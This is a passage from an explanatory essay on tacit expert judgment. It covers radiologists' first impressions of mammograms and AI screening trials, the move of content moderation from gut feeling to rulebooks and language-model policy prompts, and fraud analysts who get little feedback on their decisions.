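To act on a first impression, a radiologist would need to know whether they would have the same impression on another day. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* by having 39 readers rate the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart, seeing each image for half a second each time.

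They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The median reader's agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.52, which is moderate at best. Only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, a common minimum for research, and none reached 0.9, the usual mark of excellent reliability. Agreement between readers was poor, at 0.31.

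But the averages of all 39 readers' ratings of each image agreed almost perfectly between the two rounds, with an ICC of 0.96. So the images differ in some stable way that radiologists respond to, and each single rating is a noisy measure of it. By the standard formula for averaging ratings, the average of seven readers who agree with each other at 0.31 would have a reliability of about 0.76. A reliable average can still be wrong about cancer, because the readers might all be responding to something irrelevant.

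High ratings were more informative than low ones. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, an average of 11 contained cancer and 2 were normal. Among the 20 they rated least abnormal, 5 contained cancer and 4 were normal, which is close to what a random draw would give. Radiologists should therefore take a strong feeling that something is wrong seriously, but they shouldn't stop looking just because they don't have that feeling.

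Even a strong feeling would usually be a false alarm in real screening, where cancer is rare. About 28% of the cancers and 5% of the normal images received one of the top 20 ratings. If the same rates held for 1,000 women, 6 of whom had cancer, radiologists would have a strong feeling about one or two of the women with cancer and roughly 50 of the healthy women. That might be good enough for deciding who gets a second look, but not for a diagnosis.

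In this experiment, the evidence was even weaker for images without visible signs. The average AUC was 0.54 in the first round and 0.59 in the second. When Gandomkar and colleagues dropped the ten highest-scoring of these images, the median fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Dropping the highest scores would lower the median anyway, but the signal may be present in only some of the women who go on to develop cancer.

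Looking longer does not seem to improve the impression. Raat, Farr and colleagues compared 16 radiologists who saw each image for half a second with 11 who could look for as long as they liked but had to go by their first impression. The second group took about five and a half seconds per image and had a higher d′ but not a significantly higher AUC, so the researchers concluded that longer viewing neither strengthened nor hid the signal. The comparison is rough because the groups were made up of different people and saw somewhat different sets of images. It is also weak evidence about full readings, where a radiologist who searches carefully and finds nothing will normally overrule the initial feeling.

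Citing earlier work, Gandomkar and colleagues report that radiologists' scores on half-second views did not correlate with their scores in normal reading. A hospital therefore could not identify the radiologists with the most accurate first impressions by choosing those who read mammograms best.

### Teaching the impression with right-or-wrong feedback

A signal that nobody can describe can't be taught by explaining it. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) tried to teach it without an explanation. They recruited 19 adults with no medical training, of whom 15 finished. Participants learned from a short video what a mammogram is and what the task was, but nobody told them what cancer looks like.

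The participants did nine online training sessions, one to three days apart, and rated 720 mammograms in each. After each rating, they learned whether they had been right and whether the image was normal or abnormal, but not where the abnormality was. They could view each image for up to two and a half seconds at first, and this limit fell as they improved. Of every 180 images, 72 were normal, 54 had visible lesions, and 54 had no visible lesions but came from the breast opposite a cancer or from a woman who later developed cancer.

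The participants took the same test before training, after it, and again seven to ten days later. The test showed them 200 mammograms for half a second each, without feedback. As in the test for Levenson's pigeons, none of the images had appeared in the training.

The group's improvement was too small to rule out chance. The average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.26 in the final test. But nine of the 15 people, whom Raat and colleagues called the learners, had tended to improve from one training session to the next. Their average d′ on the test rose by 0.21, a statistically significant gain, and they improved about as much on images without lesions as on the rest. The other six showed no sign of learning the signal.

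After training, the learners had a d′ of 0.57 on images without lesions. In Evans's separate experiments, radiologists scored 0.59 on images of the opposite breast and 0.21 on images taken before a diagnosis. On visible lesions, the learners still did much worse than radiologists, who also know what the various kinds of cancer look like.

Picking out the people who improved and then reporting that they improved is risky, because some people improve by chance. To check for this, the researchers simulated 1,000 groups of participants who answered at random and sorted them in the same way. The simulated "learners" gained almost nothing on the test. This rules out pure guessing as the explanation, but the simulation did not include participants with real skill who simply became more attentive over the nine sessions. The real learners did better than chance on images without lesions before any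 training, so the feedback improved an ability they already had to some extent.

Most of the gain had disappeared about a week later, when the learners' average d′ was only 0.07 above where it had started. Raat and colleagues take this as a sign that the training had tuned the participants' vision, because people who had discovered a simple rule would probably have remembered it. With nine people, random variation between tests could also explain some of the drop.

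Radiologists' skill may need the same upkeep. Raat and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Evans in which performance on half-second views correlated with the number of cases a radiologist read per year, not with years of experience. Gandomkar and colleagues similarly found that scores on visible cancers correlated weakly with weekly caseload (0.33) and not with years of reading mammograms (−0.12). This is weak evidence on its own, because only two of the 39 such correlations they calculated were significant, about as many as chance would produce. Still, it fits both the earlier study and the novices' rapid loss of skill.

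The training study is small, but it suggests that a teacher can pass on this kind of skill without having it. The feedback came from biopsies and later diagnoses, so the organisers needed only a large collection of images with known outcomes.

### Whether software misses what radiologists sense

Software can learn from the same collection. Raat and colleagues gave their test images to a neural network that other researchers had built in 2019 to detect breast cancer. One version used only the mammogram, and another also used heat maps that a second network made by checking small patches of the image for signs of cancer.

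| Kind of test image | AUC, mammogram only | AUC, with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious lesion | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Subtle lesion | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| No lesion | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Raat and colleagues emphasised the 0.51, which is no better than guessing, and concluded that neural networks had not yet matched human perception on images of this kind. Their figures give only limited support for this. The version with heat maps had an AUC of 0.68 on images without lesions, which is clearly above chance and higher than the 0.59 that the 15 trained novices averaged across all the abnormal images, including those with obvious lesions. The network's designers had also built it to find cancer in the breast it was shown, and the images without lesions contained none.

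Screening software has since moved from retrospective tests into large trials. The most important finished trial is MASAI, in Sweden's screening programme. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10.

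The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without in *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases with AI and 93 without. The trial showed that screening with AI support was no worse than reading by two radiologists on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

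Other results favoured AI. According to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was 6.7 percentage points higher, and 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear in both groups. England has begun its own trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

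MASAI tested radiologists working with software, mostly on cancers that someone could see. Interval cancers are closer to the images in the half-second experiments. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 82. Software has improved less on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of the product that MASAI used. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

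Other software predicts a woman's risk of cancer instead of looking for a tumour. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI model identified high-risk women among those whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times as common among the high-risk women who did not then have an MRI scan as among those who did. This comparison measures the benefit of the scan more than the accuracy of the model. But the scan could make such a difference only if a fair number of the women the model chose had cancers that radiologists had missed on their mammograms, or soon developed cancer.

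The 2023 contrast between perceptive people and struggling classifiers therefore no longer holds in general, because software can now extract useful information about risk from mammograms that radiologists have passed as normal. Some of those mammograms probably contained small lesions that the radiologists overlooked, so we can't tell from the trial how well the model does when no lesion is present. Radiologists might also still notice something that the software misses. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* (2021) argued that the half-second impression adds to what either people or machines find when they read the image in detail. To settle the question, researchers would have to give radiologists and a current risk model the same images without lesions, and check whether combining their scores beats the model alone.

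They may have limited time to do this. If the impression depends on how many mammograms a radiologist reads in a year, a 44% cut in reading could weaken it, much as some endoscopists became worse at detection after working with AI.

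## Content moderation from unwritten judgment to rulebooks and AI prompts

Content moderators decide which posts, pictures and videos a platform takes down. Whether a joke is acceptable depends on the platform and its users, so no test can check a moderator's decision the way a biopsy can check a radiologist's reading of a mammogram. The nearest thing to ground truth is the judgment of people who know the policy or the community well. As the large platforms grew, they codified much of this judgment into written rules, and some now give those rules to AI models to apply.

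### From one page to eighty

Facebook's first moderators worked largely by feel. Charlotte Willner, one of them, recalled that until late 2008 most of her training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". When Dave Willner joined the moderation team, the written guidance was about a page long. It listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, but did not explain why.

YouTube started in much the same way. In mid-2006 it had 60 people to review every video users flagged, and a team of ten worked from a one-page list that included animal abuse and visible nudity. By that autumn the list had become a six-page booklet. Managers kept revising it, often by adding exceptions to earlier rules.

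In 2009, Dave Willner wrote most of a new rulebook for Facebook, about 15,000 words long. He worked from his own experience and the logic he thought was implicit in the one-page list. Jud Hoffman, the company's global policy manager, helped him turn the draft into a working manual, which had grown to over eighty pages by 2018. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,298 words in the published policies of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and 3,014 in those of Bluesky, a much smaller network.

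### Why shared judgment stopped working

The one-page list depended on moderators who resembled one another and the people whose posts they judged. Most of Facebook's moderators were recent graduates in California, and Willner described the users of the time as "mostly American college students". Both groups shared what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, so nobody had to spell out what counted as bullying. But their agreement was never complete, and Willner thought that if he told forty students to delete all racist speech, they would disagree about what was racist.

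Growth made the disagreements worse. Users uploaded 20 hours of video to YouTube every minute in May 2009 and 48 hours two years later, which left less time for delicate decisions. Facebook's users were by then spread around the world, and a Turkish user might report a Greek user's insult to Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Willner thought regional rules couldn't solve this, because both people were using the same forum. Facebook also began outsourcing moderation in 2009 and opened an office with an outsourcing partner in Hyderabad, India, in 2010.

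In an early episode in India, trainers gave a group of moderators a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual. At the bottom they added the old instruction, telling moderators to also remove anything else that felt pornographic. Hoffman recalled that incorrect decisions jumped within a day or two because the team was removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. The moderators had followed the instruction, but their sense of what was indecent differed from head office's. Their decisions were incorrect only by head office's norms, and some users in India might well have agreed with them.

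### Rules, standards and a test for threats

Legal scholars distinguish standards, which state an aim and leave its application to judgment ("don't drive too fast"), from rules, which name something observable, such as a limit of 65 miles per hour. Standards can adapt to circumstances, but they are vague, and a prejudiced official can apply them unfairly. Rules are easier to enforce and leave less room for whim, but they cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. As Willner put it, a company can't tell moderators to delete photos of ugly clothes, but it can tell them to delete photos of orange hats.

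Facebook's test for credible threats shows how a rule can replace a standard. Hoffman's team listed four details that a threat might contain: a time, a place, a method and a target. Moderators removed any post that gave three of them. The first post in the table paraphrases an example from a leaked version of the manual, and the other two are invented.

| Post | Time | Place | Method | Target | Result |
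|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to stab Lisa at the frat party" | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 details, removed |
| "I've bought the gun, Lisa. You know why." | no | no | yes | yes | 2 details, stays up |
| "I'm going to murder Lisa at the tennis club on Saturday" | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 details, removed |

The second post would alarm most people, but it has only two of the four details. A moderator who felt sure it was serious could pass it to a supervisor, but that feeling would not count in the test. The third post probably comes from a friend who expects to win at tennis. If Facebook had required only two details, moderators would have caught the second post, along with many more jokes. Like moving the cut-off for a suspicion score, this change would make the test stricter on posts but no better at telling threats from jokes.

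The manual left some room for judgment. A threat had to be possible to carry out, so a vow to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve did not count. Some threats, such as those against heads of state, counted as credible even without three details.

### What codification lost

In September 2016, the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted on Facebook a famous Vietnam War photograph of a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack. Facebook removed it, probably under its rule on nudity, and suspended Egeland's account. It also removed copies posted by the editor of the newspaper *Aftenposten* and by Norway's prime minister. The editor protested in an open letter on his front page, and within hours Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had made a mistake and would rewrite the rules.

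A moderator can see nudity in a picture, but the picture's historical importance depends on what people know about it. Willner had met the same problem with art, and remarked that there are "no art pixels" to look for. He treated art as an exception to other rules, but somebody has to think of each exception in advance. Moderators had probably removed the same photograph thousands of times before 2016. Nobody had corrected those removals, because the people who posted it were not famous.

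In a similar case, moderators correctly removed a photograph of the Boston Marathon bombing under the rule on graphic violence, and executives then restored it because it was newsworthy, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In both cases, senior people used the kind of judgment that moderators could no longer use under the rulebook.

Moderators relying on gut feeling might still have removed either picture, since both are distressing. In 2007, when YouTube still relied mainly on loose standards, its staff took down an untitled video of an Egyptian protester being beaten. Nicole Wong, a lawyer at its parent company Google, said she'd had no way of knowing that it was important evidence of a human rights abuse. YouTube put the video back and added another exception to its ban on violence. The moderator needed information about the video that neither a better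 rule nor a better instinct would have supplied.

Racial slurs are a clearer example of something rules handle badly. Hoffman said Facebook could not simply ban the worst of them, because Black Americans also use it among themselves in ways that are not hateful. Moderators from that community can often tell the difference at once, but moderators in another country can't tell it from a list of forbidden words.

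### The case for written rules

Willner wanted every post to get the same verdict no matter who reviewed it. Facebook often gave the same item to several moderators and sent it to a supervisor if they disagreed. If the moderators are going by feel, the supervisor can only add another opinion, but if they are applying a rule, the supervisor can work out who misapplied it and correct them.

Rules also make it possible to train many people quickly. Sasha Rosse, who worked with Willner to train the first team in Hyderabad, wanted rules clear enough to teach someone who had never been outside a village in the Amazon. But the manual also relied on examples. A new policy on sexual language came with thirteen, and one version of the manual had a whole page of sample pictures. Newcomers therefore learned partly by seeing how cases resembled each other, as medical students do.

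Training may also protect decisions from personal bias. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people legal problems that contained irrelevant but politically charged facts. Judges largely agreed with one another whatever their politics, and lawyers did too, to a lesser degree. Law students and members of the public tended to follow their political views. The students had also studied legal rules, so the judges' advantage probably came from practice, which supports training more than rulebooks.

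Written rules also make appeals easier, because a user can argue that a supposed threat named no place or time but has no way to contest a moderator's bad feeling. Rules do not guarantee an appeal, however. For years, Facebook let users appeal the loss of a profile or page, but not the removal of a single post.

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. This rule has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to others since February 2024. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the law or term it applied and why the content breaches it, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. A few cases are exempt, such as bulk commercial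 spam.

"I know it when I see it" would not meet this duty, but a moderator could still decide by instinct and then look for the clause that fits best. People can do this without realising it, as in the electric-shock experiments that Polanyi cited. The statement still lets the user check whether the clause covers the post, but it is weaker evidence of how the moderator reached the decision.

### Giving the policy to a language model

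Until recently, a company that wanted to automate enforcement of its rules had to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on thousands of posts that moderators had labelled. The classifier never received the policy itself. When the policy changed, people had to relabel posts and engineers had to retrain the classifier.

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe a newer method in which staff write the policy as instructions for a large language model. The instructions define each category and sometimes include examples of posts that do and do not break the rules. Software sends them to the model along with a post. The model returns a category, and the platform can then remove the post, leave it up or pass it to a person. To check the wording, staff compare the model's labels with those of human experts, then revise the policy and run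 it again.

The model can also explain its label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) announced two freely downloadable models for this purpose. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can read the reasoning, reword any unclear passage in the policy and try again without retraining the model. Dave Willner helped create CoPE, which takes the same approach and is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained the model to interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. They describe this as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task.

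OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and got credit for an item only if it was right under all of them. The larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, was right on only 46.3% of items, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, and 52.2% for an internal tool. OpenAI also reported that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could do better than a model working directly from the policy. This suggests that the labels contained something missing from the policy text, although the classifier may also just benefit from so much training on one task.

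The explanations need checking too. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including policy language that differs from the policy it was given. A platform that copied such an explanation into an Article 17 statement might give the user a reason based on a rule that does not exist.

Small changes in a policy's wording can also change a model's verdicts. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to check 2,115 users' playlist requests against a content policy. They reworded the policy without meaning to change its content. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that some users would get a different answer for no good reason.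 Clearly structured policies did best and wordy ones worst. The researchers worry that companies will start to prefer rules that models can process easily over rules that suit the people they govern.

### Policy text compared with example cases

If moderators' knowledge is partly tacit, a model should do better with examples of their decisions than with the written policy alone. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,000 Bluesky posts. In one condition, models received the full policy, which contained short definitions of each label, the reasons behind the rules, and detailed conditions and exceptions. In the other, they received the short definitions with ten past examples for each label and ten safe posts.

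The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are really bad) with recall (another name for the hit rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 with the full policy, which gives an F1 of 0.60. With examples, its F1 was 0.59, but only about 27 of the posts were unsafe, so this difference means very little. Bluesky's own system scored only 0.22 because it missed most of the unsafe posts, although everything it flagged was unsafe. Using examples cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

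Detailed rules helped the models much as they had helped Facebook's moderators. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed conditions and exceptions roughly halved the number they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) also reports gains from more detail. Fuller policies drafted by an AI system beat both short definitions and human-written examples in all five areas tested. The gains were largest for subjective categories such as harassment.

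The choice of examples also mattered. Majumdar and colleagues tried random examples, typical ones, and the past cases that most resembled the new post. Most models did best with typical examples and much worse with the closest ones, which made them flag too many posts, although exemplar theory might lead us to expect the closest cases to help most. This was probably because the close examples were all posts that Bluesky had acted against, while the ten safe examples came from a separate collection of posts by established organisations. In Nosofsky's formula, a new case looks bad if the only remembered cases near it are bad. To judge a borderline post, a model also needs examples of acceptable posts that nearly broke the rules.

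In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote) describe a system for moderating posts that set men and women against each other, often through sarcasm or insinuation. Twenty expert moderators sorted 50,000 posts into four levels of risk. The system summarises each new post, keeping its most suspicious phrases, and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If no case is similar enough, the system sends the post to a person.

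The researchers then added exemptions to the policy, which changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. The table shows the average share of posts at each risk level that each method labelled correctly.

| Method | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text, no examples | 50% | 46% |
| Retrieved examples with their old labels | 65% | 54% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 77% | 66% |
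| Fine-tuned model with an editable library | 79% | 66% |
| CaseLaw with updated labels | 84% | 83% |

In the Xiaohongshu study, examples were far more useful than the policy text, whereas on Bluesky the two did about equally well. One explanation is that hostility between the sexes is harder to define than nudity. Another is that the Xiaohongshu labels came from experienced moderators, who may have used unwritten knowledge. In the Bluesky study, the researchers labelled the posts themselves by applying Bluesky's written categories, which left little room for knowledge outside the text to affect the results. The Xiaohongshu system also had 40,000 cases to draw on, compared with about a hundred examples in the Bluesky test.

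CaseLaw's stability after the policy change depended on people deciding which old cases the exemptions covered, although Lu and colleagues stress that nobody had to retrain the model. If the affected posts were evenly spread, about 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels. CaseLaw could not have followed the change without those labels, but they don't fully explain its stability, because the fourth method also had an editable library and still lost 13 points.

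A written policy also leaves room for different readings. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same Bluesky policy, the models usually agreed. Where they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, one labelled an obscene taunt about Christ as intolerance and the other labelled it as rudeness. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. For posts that one model called rude and the other called safe, the researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. More policy text might settle some of these cases, but others seem to be real differences of opinion that someone has to decide.

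### Norms that volunteers never wrote down

On Reddit, volunteers moderate thousands of separate communities, called subreddits. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes research that found that some norms apply across the whole site, some to groups of subreddits, and some to only one. It also reports that moderators with the same goals may take quite different actions. If a newcomer copied a rule from one subreddit to another, the same wording might therefore have a different effect.

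Written rules cover only part of what members expect. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined five subreddits for people recovering from opioid addiction, which together listed 42 rules, such as respecting anonymity and not telling others what treatment to follow. The researchers had to infer the unwritten norms from signs of what each community valued and from earlier research. They could write some of these norms down, which shows that part of this knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, meaning that nobody had needed to state it before.

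Some of moderators' judgment may be harder to state. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *MoMoE* that models trained on moderators' past removals predicted new removals better than GPT-4o did from a prompt. In a forum for historians, the trained models had an F1 score of 77 out of 100, compared with 38 for GPT-4o.

### Who notices when the policy is out of date

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to relying on prompts alone, mainly because moderation involves more than applying written rules. By discussing difficult cases and hearing appeals, moderators notice that a word has acquired a new meaning or that members no longer tolerate something. If an AI model makes the decisions, moderators lose the practice that keeps this knowledge up to date. The community may then start rewording its rules to suit the model,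 and may have nobody well placed to see what has gone wrong.

A written policy is easy to change. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator can edit one sentence instead of waiting for engineers to retrain a classifier. OpenAI says its internal tool lets it update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, and that this approach works especially well when a harm is new or changing. In a fast-moving situation, this is an advantage over both classifiers and large teams of people, who also have to learn each new rule.

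But an edit takes minutes only once somebody knows what to write. Willner could draft Facebook's rulebook because he had experience with the cases, and the exemptions at Xiaohongshu came from experts. Each edit also needs testing, since Palla and colleagues found that even a change of punctuation can alter individual verdicts. Testing requires people who can say what the right verdicts are. The reply therefore doesn't answer the objection, although Neumann and colleagues argue from how moderation works and did not measure any loss of skill. A platform could reduce the risk by having people regularly judge a sample of posts without seeing the model's answer. This would show where the model's verdicts no longer matched the community's, and give moderators some of the practice they need.

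### TikTok's moderators in Berlin

According to Neumann and colleagues, many of the largest platforms have scaled back or removed human moderation, and the remaining moderators mostly handle borderline cases and appeals or label training data. The OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (February 2025) recorded that TikTok was cutting jobs in trust and safety, the department responsible for moderation, and giving more of the work to AI.

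The best-documented dispute took place in Berlin. Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks restructuring, reported that TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in the city, 150 in trust and safety and 15 in the live video division. Staff went on strike in July and September 2025, after the company refused to negotiate with their union, ver.di, over notice periods and severance pay. European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* quotes one of their slogans: "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!"

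The slogan is plausible, because companies usually train classifiers on moderators' verdicts, and heise online's *Berlin* also reported that the staff had trained the AI that was taking their jobs. But part of the work was to go to outside contractors, whose working conditions the union ver.di called significantly worse, according to its statement in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025). TikTok evidently still expected to need human judgment about German-language posts. The company's models could retain what they had learned from the Berlin team's past verdicts, but when German slang or politics changed, the contractors would have to supply new verdicts.

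## Fraud analysts who seldom learn whether they were right

Card fraud has a firmer ground truth than content moderation, because whether the cardholder made a payment doesn't depend on what anyone considers acceptable. But the analyst who decides whether a suspicious payment goes through often never learns who made it.

### From a risk score to a verdict

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer screens payments for fraud. A model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. In autumn 2019, software normally approved payments that scored below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Payments in between went to a human analyst.

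The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and apparent location, and the history of the card or account. They usually decide within a minute or so whether to approve the payment, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. Since the software has already dealt with the clear cases, even a skilled analyst will make many mistakes on the rest.

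Banks also employ analysts to look for money laundering and terrorist financing. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), these analysts decide whether an alert has an innocent explanation, needs further monitoring or justifies a full investigation. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that financial-crime teams spend about 27% of their hours on false alarms. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, warns that an analyst's judgment after hundreds of alerts is rarely the same as after dozens.

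### What the red flags leave out

For *Banks as security actors*, Bosma (2022) spent three months observing staff at a major Dutch bank. Dutch banks must report transactions that meet written criteria, such as a cash deposit of €10,000 or more onto a credit card. They must also report anything they have reason to believe is connected with money laundering or terrorism. The second duty depends on judgment, and banks have tried to turn that judgment into rules.

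One intelligence analyst told Bosma about a search for people who had left to fight in Syria. The analyst thought of everything they might do, such as buying a ticket and withdrawing cash in southern Turkey. The search produced between 20,000 and 22,000 hits, and the bank could report two of them. Another common red flag was shopping at survival stores, but a compliance officer pointed out that half the country buys outdoor equipment when the camping season starts.

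Experience sometimes made analysts less suspicious. Donations to religious institutions could look odd to a new analyst but normal to one who had seen many of them. In terms of exemplar theory, the experienced analyst remembered more acceptable cases similar to the current one.

Some useful cues never reach the analyst's screen or the monitoring software. Experienced compliance officers remembered customers who came to the counter with someone else and appeared to be making the transaction for that person.

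The retailer's analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they formed a mental picture of each purchase from the customer's details and the card's history. Their managers also kept changing the analysts' goals, for instance at busy times such as Black Friday. Someone could easily write those goals down, so the analysts' knowledge of them is relational in Collins's sense.

Analysts can pass on at least some of the rest. For *Informing the development of a fraud prevention toolset*, Ormerod, Ball and Morley (2012) studied insurance-fraud investigators at work and used what they learned to design software for inexperienced claims handlers. The software sifts claims for possible problems and helps handlers record anomalies and build an argument. But such field studies are better at showing what experts pay attention to than whether they are right to do so.

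### The mistakes that come back

If an analyst approves a fraudulent card payment, the real cardholder will probably notice and dispute it. The retailer then has to return the money in a chargeback, perhaps weeks later. If the analyst blocks a payment, there is nothing to dispute, and a thief and an honest customer may both go away. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines which cases the decision-maker learns the truth about.

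Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 alerts, blocking 100 payments and approving 900. Of the blocked payments, 40 are legitimate, and of the approved ones, 20 are fraudulent. All 20 missed frauds come back as chargebacks, but only 4 of the 40 wrongly blocked customers complain. Going by this feedback, the analyst would naturally conclude that they should be stricter, because they hear about five times as many wrong approvals as wrong blocks, even though they made twice as many wrong blocks.

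The table shows what happens if the analyst blocks another 100 alerts, of which 10 are fraud.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts blocked | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 10 |
| Customers wrongly blocked | 40 | 130 |
| Complaints from those customers | 4 | 13 |
| Mistakes the analyst hears about | 24 | 23 |
| All mistakes | 60 | 140 |

The analyst seems to have improved slightly, but is making more than twice as many mistakes. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud cost their retailer three times the value of the payment, and a wrongly blocked sale 0.8 times. If all payments are the same size, the total cost rises from the value of 92 payments to 134, while the cost of the mistakes the analyst hears about falls from 63 to 40. Being stricter would save money only if a missed fraud cost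 more than nine times as much as a wrong block.

The researchers had the same problem with their estimate. They could not tell from the retailer's data how often a blocked customer paid another way, so they assumed that half did.

A company that records every blocked payment as fraud also passes its mistakes on to its models. In the original example, its files would list 120 payments as fraud, though 40 were honest purchases. A model trained on those files would learn to block customers like those who made the honest purchases.

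A company can pay to find out how often its analysts block honest customers. It could contact a random 20 of the 100 blocked customers, and would expect to find about 8 honest ones. This would take a little over three hours at ten minutes each, the time Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed for an escalated case. The company could also approve a small random sample of cheap purchases that the analyst wanted to block, and wait to see which ones lead to chargebacks.

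The retailer's analysts said that in their normal work they periodically got feedback on their overall performance and saw particular cases they had got wrong. They can learn from this, but unless someone investigates blocked payments, most of those cases will be frauds they missed.

Money-laundering analysts get even less feedback on their judgments. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out that laundering has no direct victim, so it can go undetected for longer than card fraud. Reporting a transaction seldom settles whether it was laundering, either. Bosma cites a Europol finding that only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports lead to further investigation.

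These analysts are also under pressure to be too strict. Staff at Bosma's bank said 90–95% of alerts were false alarms, in line with the rest of the sector. The bank still set its thresholds to produce more alerts, because staff feared that neither the public nor the regulator would forgive a missed terrorist payment.

### The same three analysts, tested twice

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional analysts on real payments from the retailer's review band, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the data about each payment, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The researchers compared three standard methods of producing these lists.

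Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts but with payments they had not seen before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and the analysts could escalate a case. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.

| Experiment | Information shown | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
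| Jesus and colleagues | Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| | Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| | Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Data only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 |
| | Data and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 |
| | Data, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 |

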